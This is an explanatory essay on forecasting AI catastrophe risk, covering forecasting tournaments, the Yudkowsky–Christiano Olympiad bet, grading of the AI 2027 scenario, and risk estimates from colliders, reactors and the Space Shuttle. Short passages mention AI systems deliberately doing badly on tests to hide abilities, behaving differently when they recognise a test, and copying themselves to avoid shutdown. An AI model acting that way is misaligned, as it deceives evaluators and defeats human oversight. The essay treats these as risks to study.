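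This comparison gives the interviews an advantage. People who write questions for forecasting sites usually aren't looking for indicators, and McCaslin and colleagues chose the sites' questions by popularity. Most of the interview questions had already passed a screening based partly on quick ratings by the same superforecasters. The averages also depend on very few people. One strongly positive opinion raised the score of the question about shutting people out of ordinary life a lot, and every question had at least one rater who expected to learn little or nothing from it.

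The scores also reflect how people expect to change their minds, and those expectations may be wrong. Between July 2023 and early 2024, the superforecasters' average estimate of the risk of extinction from AI rose from 0.25% to 0.94%, largely because two of them changed their minds, although none of the questions resolves before 2030. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again as the questions resolve, to see whether they update as they said they would.

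Eleven specialists, whose average estimate of extinction by AI was about 17%, also rated some of the questions. They expected to learn most from whether, by 2070, anyone will have built an AI that is highly capable and does well on tests of alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend). They gave this question a score of 14.7%, while the superforecasters gave it only 0.4%. The specialists' average score was 5.9% for questions that resolve between 2040 and 2070, but only 0.63% for those that resolve by 2030. The questions they found most useful will resolve too late to guide current decisions. The question the superforecasters rated highest has a similar drawback, because it would provide a warning only after a million people had died.

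### What would narrow the disagreement

Two people can both find a question informative and still disagree as much as before. To find questions that would reduce disagreement, the Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to identify why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project.

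The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned group had eleven specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups discussed how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which they defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

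From start to end, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk received after GPT-4's release, not to the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

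One of the best near-term questions was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would worry them. The concerned participants said they would be somewhat reassured if several more years of progress passed without one. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer should on average shrink the disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%.

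An average of 5% can include larger changes in one direction. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned participant who starts at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of resolving yes. A yes would lower their estimate to 6.2%, while a no would raise it only to 29.7%. Several questions together might also explain more than the best one alone. However, two of the most popular subjects in debates about AI, its near-term economic effects and its progress on many particular abilities, did not produce strong questions. Participants expected to learn more from whether their own peers changed their minds.

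Questions that resolve by 2030 can't do much to settle the disagreement, because much of it concerns a later period. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being.

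Rosenberg and colleagues also found a more general difference in outlook. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants tended to start from what happened to other animals when humans arrived. A surprising result in 2030 might shift someone's estimate without changing this outlook.

### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two well-known writers on AI risk, tried to turn a disagreement of this kind into a bet. In the autumn of 2021, they discussed whether AI would transform the world gradually or abruptly. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected smooth, accelerating growth, with large economic effects before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky expected something closer to business as usual until a sudden and probably fatal change.

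Smooth growth and abrupt change are very different forecasts, but they predict much the same next few years, because smooth growth starts with modest changes and the years before an abrupt change look ordinary. Christiano thought a real disagreement should lead to different predictions that someone could check. Yudkowsky thought the eventual outcome could be easier to predict than the steps leading to it, just as people could use physics to predict that a probe would one day reach the Moon without knowing when.

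Yudkowsky and Christiano did disagree about some more distant events. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's view made it more likely that, before the world ended, the world economy would double within four years. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could win only when the end was already close. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) writes that they also looked for an event Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

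They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the contests of 2022 to 2025 would win a gold medal in it. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. If AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would then give Yudkowsky's view two thirds of the weight. If AI failed, the ratio would be 0.92/0.84, or 1.095, in Christiano's favour, and Christiano's share would rise only from 50% to 52%. Christiano expressed the same figures in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit and Christiano about an eighth of a bit.

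In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A Manifold market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, resolved yes that December, with Christiano's confirmation. Traders had earlier argued over whether a newer model could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano told them it couldn't, because the AI had to exist before the contest.

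The factor of two applies to the probabilities the men stated, and to their theories only if those probabilities came from the theories. Christiano warned in advance that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was almost no earlier trend to extend, and companies had invested little in proving theorems, so a surprise would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in areas where many people are competing. He still expected a gold medal to raise his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, which multiplies the odds by 2.3. A commenter thought that even doubling Yudkowsky's relative weight was far too much and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much, since neither man had thought carefully about the question.

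For example, if careful reasoning would have given gold an 11% chance under the gradual view and 13% under the abrupt view, the ratio would be only 1.18, and even odds would become 54% to 46% in favor of the abrupt view.

Luck with the problems weakens the evidence further. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* tried to distinguish informative results from those that would only cause excitement. Afterwards, its *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the gold medals were weak evidence of progress. On a difficulty scale devised by a coach of the US team, the five solved problems rated between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one rated 50. In 2024, a specialised Google system had already solved a problem rated 40. The new models were impressively reliable, in Epoch AI's view, but they had almost no chance to show new abilities. In an ordinary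 year, with two hard problems, the result would have been more informative. Christiano had said in 2022 that much of AI's chance of gold came from the possibility that one of the four contests would be easy.

Christiano wanted more bets. Suppose they had found many independent questions to which he assigned 8% and Yudkowsky 16%. If Yudkowsky's numbers were right, each question would move the odds towards him by 0.05 bits on average, because he would gain one bit 16% of the time and lose an eighth of a bit the rest of the time. Reaching odds of twenty to one would take nearly ninety questions. If Christiano's numbers were right, reaching the same odds in his favour would take more than a hundred.

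### Grading a scenario as it unfolds

A detailed scenario can supply many predictions at once. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI fully automating coding and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) expresses each quantitative result as a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast.

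Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%. They weighted this figure by category of prediction so that a category with many entries doesn't dominate. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo consider these less reliable. In July 2026 they added that newer data put the overall pace at about 75%.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
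|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation of a leading AI company | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Some of the grades depend on judgment. Progress in the length of coding task that AI can complete was 1.04 times as fast as the central forecast of the authors' April 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error. Their measure of how much AI speeds up AI research fell behind the forecast mainly because they lowered their estimate of its starting value. A grader with no stake in the scenario might have made different choices, although the authors published their predictions and grades for others to check.

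Lifland and Kokotajlo also use the pace to adjust the scenario's dates. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted speed, the period between automated coding and superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking up 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers moves the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

This adjustment assumes that the takeoff will happen and changes only its date. The predictions for 2025 concern revenue, test scores and computing power, and someone who expects decades of steady progress might have forecast these just as well. If the observed pace was 50% likely on the takeoff view and 45% likely on the steady view, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. The grading also can't settle a disagreement between its two authors, Kokotajlo and Lifland. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the time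 from automated coding to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. Testing either estimate requires data from after AI has automated coding.

### Conditional forecasts and causal ones

An indicator can be informative without causing the outcome it helps predict. A fire is more likely when a smoke alarm is sounding, but removing the alarm's battery doesn't make the house safer. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal, and some clearly aren't. One of their questions is whether developers will have to shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power. A yes would raise most people's estimate of the danger because it would show that such systems exist, although the shutdown itself would presumably make the world safer.

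Governments want to know what would happen if they acted, so mistaking a conditional forecast for a causal one can mislead them badly. In the example at the start, the risk is 30% if the indicator happens and 5% if it doesn't. If the indicator only reveals a danger, a government that prevented the indicator would still face a risk of 10%, not 5%. For example, banning METR's tests would make an alarming result from METR much less likely, but it wouldn't make AI any less dangerous.

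In Alexander's political example, someone asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy helps the Democrats win and then continues. Here is a version with invented numbers, in which the winner has no effect on the economy.

| Economy in 2026 | Chance of this | Democrats win | Bad economy in 2027, whoever wins |
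|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 50% | 40% | 20% |

The chance of a bad economy in 2027 is 53% if the Democrats win and 33% if they lose. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but a voter who chose the Republicans to protect the economy would gain nothing.

The remedy is to compare cases where the economy is in the same state. When it is already bad, the chance is 70% whoever wins, so the difference disappears. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could do this with many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast one by one, but AI could do it at modest expense. At least one company tries something similar. The method can still go wrong if nobody thinks to include the variable that matters, and Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

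Forecasts of causal effects are difficult to score because nobody can, for example, rerun an election with a different winner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Freeciv games, however, researchers can replay a saved position many times, with and without a single change. The difference in how often a result follows is the true causal effect of that change, and researchers can score forecasts against it.

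Alexander argues for using games because forecasters may lose about as much accuracy when they move from ordinary to causal questions in a game as they do in the real world, even though the real world is harder to forecast overall. But game software records everything that could affect the result, while in politics people may not have measured the decisive variable. A forecaster who confuses signs with causes in Freeciv will probably do the same elsewhere, but may still fail on a question about AI policy even after doing well in the game.

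### If the change gives no warning

All these methods need something to happen before the main event. An abrupt change may have no precursor, in which case even a perfectly designed indicator provides no information. To see how much this matters, suppose the 10% risk comes from two kinds of catastrophe, one that never happens unless the indicator appears first and another that is equally likely whether or not it appears. As before, the indicator has a 20% chance of appearing.

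| Share of the risk that gives warning | Risk if the indicator happens | Risk if it doesn't | Share of what there is to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 0% | 57% |
| Half | 30% | 5% | 14% |
| None | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The middle row is the opening example, and it shows that half of the danger could arrive without warning even with a fairly good indicator. In the bottom row, the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever happens, as it is for quiet years under a threshold hypothesis.

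Barnett and Thiergart give reasons to take the lower rows seriously. One breakthrough might produce a precursor and the dangerous ability together, or a system might deliberately do badly on a test to hide what it can do. Deliberate failure would undermine the METR question in particular, because a dangerous system would then be producing the reassuring answer on purpose. Testers can still prevent some misuse by catching an ability after training and before release. But if the system itself has harmful goals, training it and using it inside the company may already be dangerous.

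These arguments show that a catastrophe could come without warning, but not that it probably would. Forecasters can still state how much of their estimate comes from catastrophes that would give no warning, so that others can judge how reassured to be if there are no warning signs in 2030. Early events may not reveal whether that share is right. In the table, the indicator has a 20% chance in every row, so whether it happens is no evidence about which row is correct.

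## Judging the argument when the outcome is unavailable

If a change might come without warning, forecasters can't count on early events to test their predictions. They can still examine the argument behind a prediction and look at how similar arguments fared in fields that eventually developed a track record.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Suppose a safety report concludes that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability of disaster if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster, A the statement that the argument is sound, and P(X|A) the probability of X given A. The probability that a reader actually wants is

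P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, its argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is, then the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the total. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so making the same calculation more precise would hardly help.

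The correction matters only for extreme claims. With the same numbers, an estimate of 10% would become 9.99%. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a mistake could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than the report says, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall very little and rise a great deal. A forecast that disaster is nearly certain needs to be corrected downward.

To find out how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other work. Journals retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but under one statistical model the figure would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding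 or copying. None of these is quite the rate that the formula needs, because many errors leave the conclusion intact and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. A figure of 1 in 1,000 seems reasonable for a careful report, but nobody has measured the rate for safety reports in particular.

Ord and colleagues also distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. Checking the calculations would have caught neither of these errors, but it would have caught the one that lost NASA a spacecraft at Mars in 1999, when one program used imperial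 units where another expected metric ones.

The weakest part of the method is the guess at how large the risk is if the argument is flawed. A flawed argument for safety doesn't mean the danger is real, and the answer depends heavily on this guess. If a report claims a risk of one in a billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the overall risk is about one in a billion plus a thousandth of the guessed risk.

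| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea how likely disaster is if the safety argument is flawed. They therefore work backwards from the largest acceptable risk. Suppose society would tolerate an experiment that causes 1,000 deaths on average. With 6.5 billion people alive, that allows a 1.5-in-10-million chance of killing everyone. If the safety argument has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw must be below 0.15%. A defender of the experiment then has to justify that specific number, and may well be able to, for instance if the disaster would require several unlikely pieces of physics to be true at once.

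Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that it won't end the world. Without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to do so. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk still becomes about one in ten million.

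### Safety arguments for particle colliders

Some people feared that the Brookhaven collider might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert the whole Earth into a different form of matter. Physicists used natural collisions in space to argue that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to rule out.

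The argument that the collider was safe ignored the observation selection effect, and critics pointed this out only after the collider had been running for five years. The corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so finding a flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean that the danger is greater.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the argument that the Large Hadron Collider was safe changed several times. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that this one might. CERN, the European laboratory that runs the collider, then argued that any black holes would evaporate at once, but a leading theorist questioned this. In 2008 CERN turned to evidence from stars.

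Scientists normally revise their arguments in response to criticism, but the conclusion stayed the same each time the reasons changed, which suggests that the physicists' confidence was never based entirely on the published reasons. Johnson also notes that all five members of CERN's safety group were CERN physicists, and that one CERN theorist called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion". Johnson advises judges who can't check the physics to consider the experts' interests and the length of the argument, because a long chain of reasoning leaves more room for bias. He adds that none of this shows that the collider is dangerous.

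Ord and colleagues prefer the 2008 version because it combined several arguments. Black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three arguments each had an independent 1-in-100 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail would be one in a million. But arguments that rely on some of the same physics are not fully independent, and engineers have learned that this kind of dependence can make joint failure much more likely.

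### Nuclear reactors

Engineers can estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened by breaking it down into smaller failures that have happened before. An event tree starts with an initial fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree shows how each system could fail, and engineers use records of broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes to estimate how likely those failures are. They multiply the probabilities along each path to an accident and add up the results.

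In 1966 General Electric estimated that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance per year of a catastrophic failure. It got this figure by multiplying the failure rates of three major subsystems, each expected to fail once in a hundred years. This is correct only if the subsystems fail independently. If there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a flood that disables all three, the total risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year.

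The Fukushima nuclear plant had 13 backup diesel generators, and in 2011 a single tsunami disabled 12 of them. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, calculates that if each generator had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be about 1 in 100 billion.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first comprehensive study of this kind and took about 60 people three years. It put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and gave a factor of five either way as the uncertainty in its accident probabilities. It acknowledged that nobody could prove its list of accidents complete, but considered a missing one unlikely to change the overall risk much. There was too little operating experience to test the estimate. American reactors of this type had run for about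 200 reactor-years without a core melting, which would have been 82% likely even if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 per reactor per year.

Three years later, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reviewed the study for the NRC in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They found the method sound but could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. The study had paid too little attention to failures with a common cause, which made the estimate too low, but had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which made it too high. Lewis and colleagues were certain only that the stated range was much too narrow. Science Applications, Inc., writing from the nuclear industry's side in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, largely agreed about the range. It argued that the central estimate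 was probably 12 times too high and the range too narrow by a factor of 13.

In January 1979 the NRC told Congress that it no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). It still allowed its staff to use the study to compare one design or type of accident with another.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant that its operators misunderstood. *The Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC's historical account, notes that the 1975 study had named small leaks and human error as major sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained the previous year that the NRC wasn't giving these findings enough weight in its research and regulation. The most useful part of the study was therefore its ranking of dangers, although most of the public argument had been about its estimate of the total risk.

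The total is still hard to check. NRC staff count one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years at American reactors of the type the study covered. At the 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one such accident over that period would be about 17%, so the record is compatible with the estimate. It is also compatible with a rate several times higher.

The worldwide record looks much worse. Raju counts eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years, or about 1 in 1,900. He mainly criticizes the companies selling newer reactors, whose models gave rates between 1 and 7 in 10 million per reactor per year. Even at the highest of these rates, only 0.01 accidents would be expected over the whole period. Raju finds that no reasonable allowance for improving safety or for regional differences can reconcile the models with the record.

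NRC staff object that pooling the world's reactors treats a 1970s Soviet design like a modern American one. Differences in design and location alone can change the estimated risk more than tenfold, and operators have made many improvements after past accidents. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, use near misses, which are much more common than accidents. They find major improvements since Three Mile Island and a recent rate close to current model estimates, mainly for Western reactors. The median recent model estimate for 61 American reactors is about 1 in 20,000, the same as in 1975.

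Even if the NRC is right about pooling, the historical rate can supply the number that Ord and colleagues had to guess. Suppose a company claims a risk of 7 in 10 million for a new reactor, and there is a 1% chance that its model is badly wrong and the reactor is no safer than past ones. The overall risk is then

0.99 × 0.0000007 + 0.01 × 0.00052 = 0.0000059,

or about eight times the company's figure. For AI there is no such rate to fall back on.

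### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, reported a large disagreement within NASA about the risk of catastrophic failure. According to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), managers had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100.

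About 1 in 25 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, which was already some evidence against the managers' number. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that a crewed vehicle was necessarily much more reliable. They rejected this reference class without offering another, and they treated the requirement that the vehicle be safe as evidence that it was safe.

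NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. If the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 had been right, the chance of losing at least two would have been less than one in a million. Under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. Exactly two losses were about 260,000 times more likely under the engineers' estimate than under the managers'. Few forecasts of rare events get such a clear test, and this one was possible only because the two estimates were a thousand times apart and the loss of a Shuttle could happen more than once.

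Even the engineers appear to have been too optimistic about the early flights. collectSPACE reports that a later NASA study put the risk of loss at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was *Challenger*'s. If those figures are right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss. *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how NASA combined its latest risk model with 30 years of flight experience to estimate the risk at earlier stages. This method lets analysts include faults that nobody knew about at the time, but the estimates still come from a model, and nobody can repeat the early flights to check them.

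New rockets generally do worse than their risk models predict. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that the models usually describe a mature vehicle, after tests and early flights have exposed most of the design faults. They propose estimating the risk of a first flight from the record of other rockets' early flights. A forecast about any new kind of system may also be too optimistic if it assumes the builders have already found the important problems.

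The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports that just after the 1986 *Challenger* accident, a NASA contractor put the risk of losing a shuttle on a given flight at 1 in 78, then lowered it to 1 in 248 in the mid-1990s to reflect safety improvements. NASA lost *Columbia* in 2003, and a later model gave 1 in 85. One loss in the 110 flights after *Challenger* is too little evidence to tell which of the last two estimates was closer, because the chance of at least one loss was 36% at 1 in 248 and 73% at 1 in 85.

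The engineers' most valuable contribution was to identify a specific way the launch could fail. Six months before the accident, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the booster rockets, warned in a memo that failing seals could cause a catastrophe. The evening before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that the weather was too cold for the seals. Price recounts that NASA officials objected and the company's managers then overruled their engineers. Someone deciding whether to launch the next morning needed to know about the seals much more than whether the average risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 50.

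### Reliability that no one can test

For a machine that engineers can run many times, it may seem better to skip the theory and simply test it. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, explained the limits of this in a 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software that flies an airliner may need to fail less than about once in a billion hours. If a program fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is

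e^(−λ*T*).

To be 95% confident that a program fails less than once per billion hours, testers must run it for about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. A program that failed once per billion hours would have only a 5% chance of running that long without failing. Running a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years. If the program fails during the test and the programmers correct it, they have a new program, and they need a further argument to count the earlier hours as evidence for it.

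Butler and Finelli argued that engineers can't avoid such long tests by having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a thousand hours, and do so independently, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But proving independence at this level, they argued, would take as much testing as proving the reliability directly. Experiments had already shown that separate programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. The example of General Electric's three subsystems has the same weakness.

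Their argument shows only that testing can't give this much confidence, not that the software is unsafe. The same arithmetic applies to testing AI. If a model completes 10,000 independent trials without doing anything catastrophic, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, provided the trials resemble real use. If the model can recognise a test and behave differently in it, testers can't draw even that conclusion.

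### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

When there is no track record and too little testing, risk analysts often rely on expert judgment for the missing numbers. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for deciding how much weight to give each expert. The experts estimate the quantities of interest, along with others in the same field whose true values they don't know but the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a low, middle and high value, which they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being above the true value.

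About one true answer in ten should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's range. If five out of ten do, the expert's calibration is very doubtful, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about 0.2% of the time. Cooke's calibration score is a probability of this kind, calculated from where the true answers fall among the three values the expert gave. A separate information score rewards narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the two scores multiplied together, but an expert whose calibration score falls below a certain level gets no weight.

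Weights chosen to fit one set of questions will look good on that set, so a fair test has to use others. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the known questions in each of 33 studies and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination beat a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies, as measured by the product of calibration and information, which Cooke's weights are designed to improve. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, and the simple average was somewhat better calibrated, so someone who cares mainly about avoiding overconfidence might prefer the average.

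These tests check whether skill carries over from some questions in a study to others of the same kind, but not whether it carries over to the quantities the organisers wanted to know, which often remain unknown for decades. The assumption that it carries over this far is plausible for a volcanologist who is tested on past eruptions and forecasts the next one. For AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, no comparable questions have known answers. Weighting people by their accuracy on nearby questions might also change very little. Given the near-zero correlations in the XPT, giving its more accurate forecasters extra weight would probably have left the average estimate of long-run risk almost unchanged.

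### Models of AI takeoff

Like the early reactor studies, models of AI takeoff combine partly measurable quantities to predict an unprecedented event. Sarma and colleagues recommend that people outside the AI companies test these models as rigorously as climate and economic models are tested. The testers should vary the assumptions to see which ones determine the result, and compare the predictions with what happens.

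An example shows why the assumptions need close attention. Suppose the length of task an AI system can complete now takes five months to double. The table shows how long that length would take to grow a thousandfold (ten doublings) or a millionfold (twenty), depending on whether the doublings speed up.

| Each doubling takes | A thousand times longer | A million times longer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 2.7 years | 3.7 years |
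| The same time | 4.2 years | 8.3 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 6.6 years | 24 years |

In the top row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 50 months, and task length in the model becomes infinite at that point. The choice of row matters more than anything else, but it is hard to tell from a few years of noisy data whether doublings are shortening by 10% or staying the same.

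The 2025 timelines model behind *AI 2027*, the scenario whose authors later graded its predictions, included a curve like the one in the table's top row. The blogger titotal criticised the model in detail that June, partly because the curve made the answer insensitive to things that ought to matter. In the top row, an AI system that starts from tasks a thousand times shorter reaches the same goal only 11 months later. When a model gives nearly the same date for very different starting points, the date depends mostly on the shape of the curve.

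titotal also compared the model with the past, a check that modellers call backtesting. If doublings take five months now and each has taken 10% less time than the one before, then ten doublings ago they should have taken about 14 months. Anyone can compare this with the measurements. titotal found that the model's curve fitted METR's earlier data poorly, and that a graph the authors had publicised did not match the curve in their model. A poor fit to the past doesn't prove that progress won't accelerate in future, since AI may only now be starting to speed up AI research. But it does mean that the past data don't support that particular curve, and that the case for it has to rest on theory.

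The forecast that each doubling would take less time than the last had a theoretical basis. A person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one without learning much that is new, so each doubling may require fewer new skills than the one before. This makes some acceleration plausible, but it doesn't imply a rate of 10%.

Eli Lifland, replying for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, accepted that titotal had found some mistakes and unclear explanations, and they paid titotal $500 in thanks. But he maintained that the criticisms didn't overturn their main conclusion that AI might well surpass the best human coders by 2027. He also challenged others to build a better model. They replaced the model that December, and the new one gave later dates.

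Lifland may have been right that the conclusion could survive the model's faults, but if so, it depended largely on evidence outside the model. The formula of Ord and colleagues makes it possible to see how much. Suppose the model gives an 80% chance of some milestone by a certain date, a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is sound, and the reader would otherwise put the chance at 20%. The overall probability is

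0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%.

Raising the model's figure from 80% to 90% would add only 3 percentage points to this, while raising the reader's other estimate from 20% to 30% would add 7.

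## Funding and policy decisions made without a record

A funder or a government usually needs to know only whether a probability is above the level at which acting becomes worthwhile, and rough estimates are sometimes enough for that.

### When the probability matters

Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would cut by a tenth the chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. If the chance is *p*, the programme prevents an expected loss of *p* × 0.1 × $10 trillion, or *p* × $1 trillion. It breaks even when *p* is 0.1%. In general, a programme that costs *C* and cuts the chance of a loss *L* by a fraction *r* breaks even when

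*p* = *C* / (*r* × *L*).

| Chance of the catastrophe | Expected loss prevented | Gain after paying for the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.1 billion | −$0.9 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | 0 |
| 0.38% | $3.8 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| 3% | $30 billion | $29 billion |

If the two estimates were 0.38% and 3%, the XPT's medians for extinction caused by AI, the disagreement would not affect the decision, because the programme would be worth its cost under both. With estimates of 0.01% and 1%, it would be worth funding only under the higher one. A funder who thought these two equally likely to be right would still fund the programme, since the average net gain is $4.05 billion. But it should be willing to spend up to $450 million to find out first which estimate is right, because there is a 50% chance that doing so would avoid a net loss of $900 million.

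A programme's effect is usually as hard to verify as the danger. If this programme cut the risk by a hundredth instead of a tenth, the break-even chance would rise to 1%, which lies between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%. Even with a cut of a tenth, the break-even chance would rise to 0.5%, also between the two estimates, if the funder had other projects that return $5 for every dollar, because the programme would have to return at least as much.

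### From measured outcomes to "hits"

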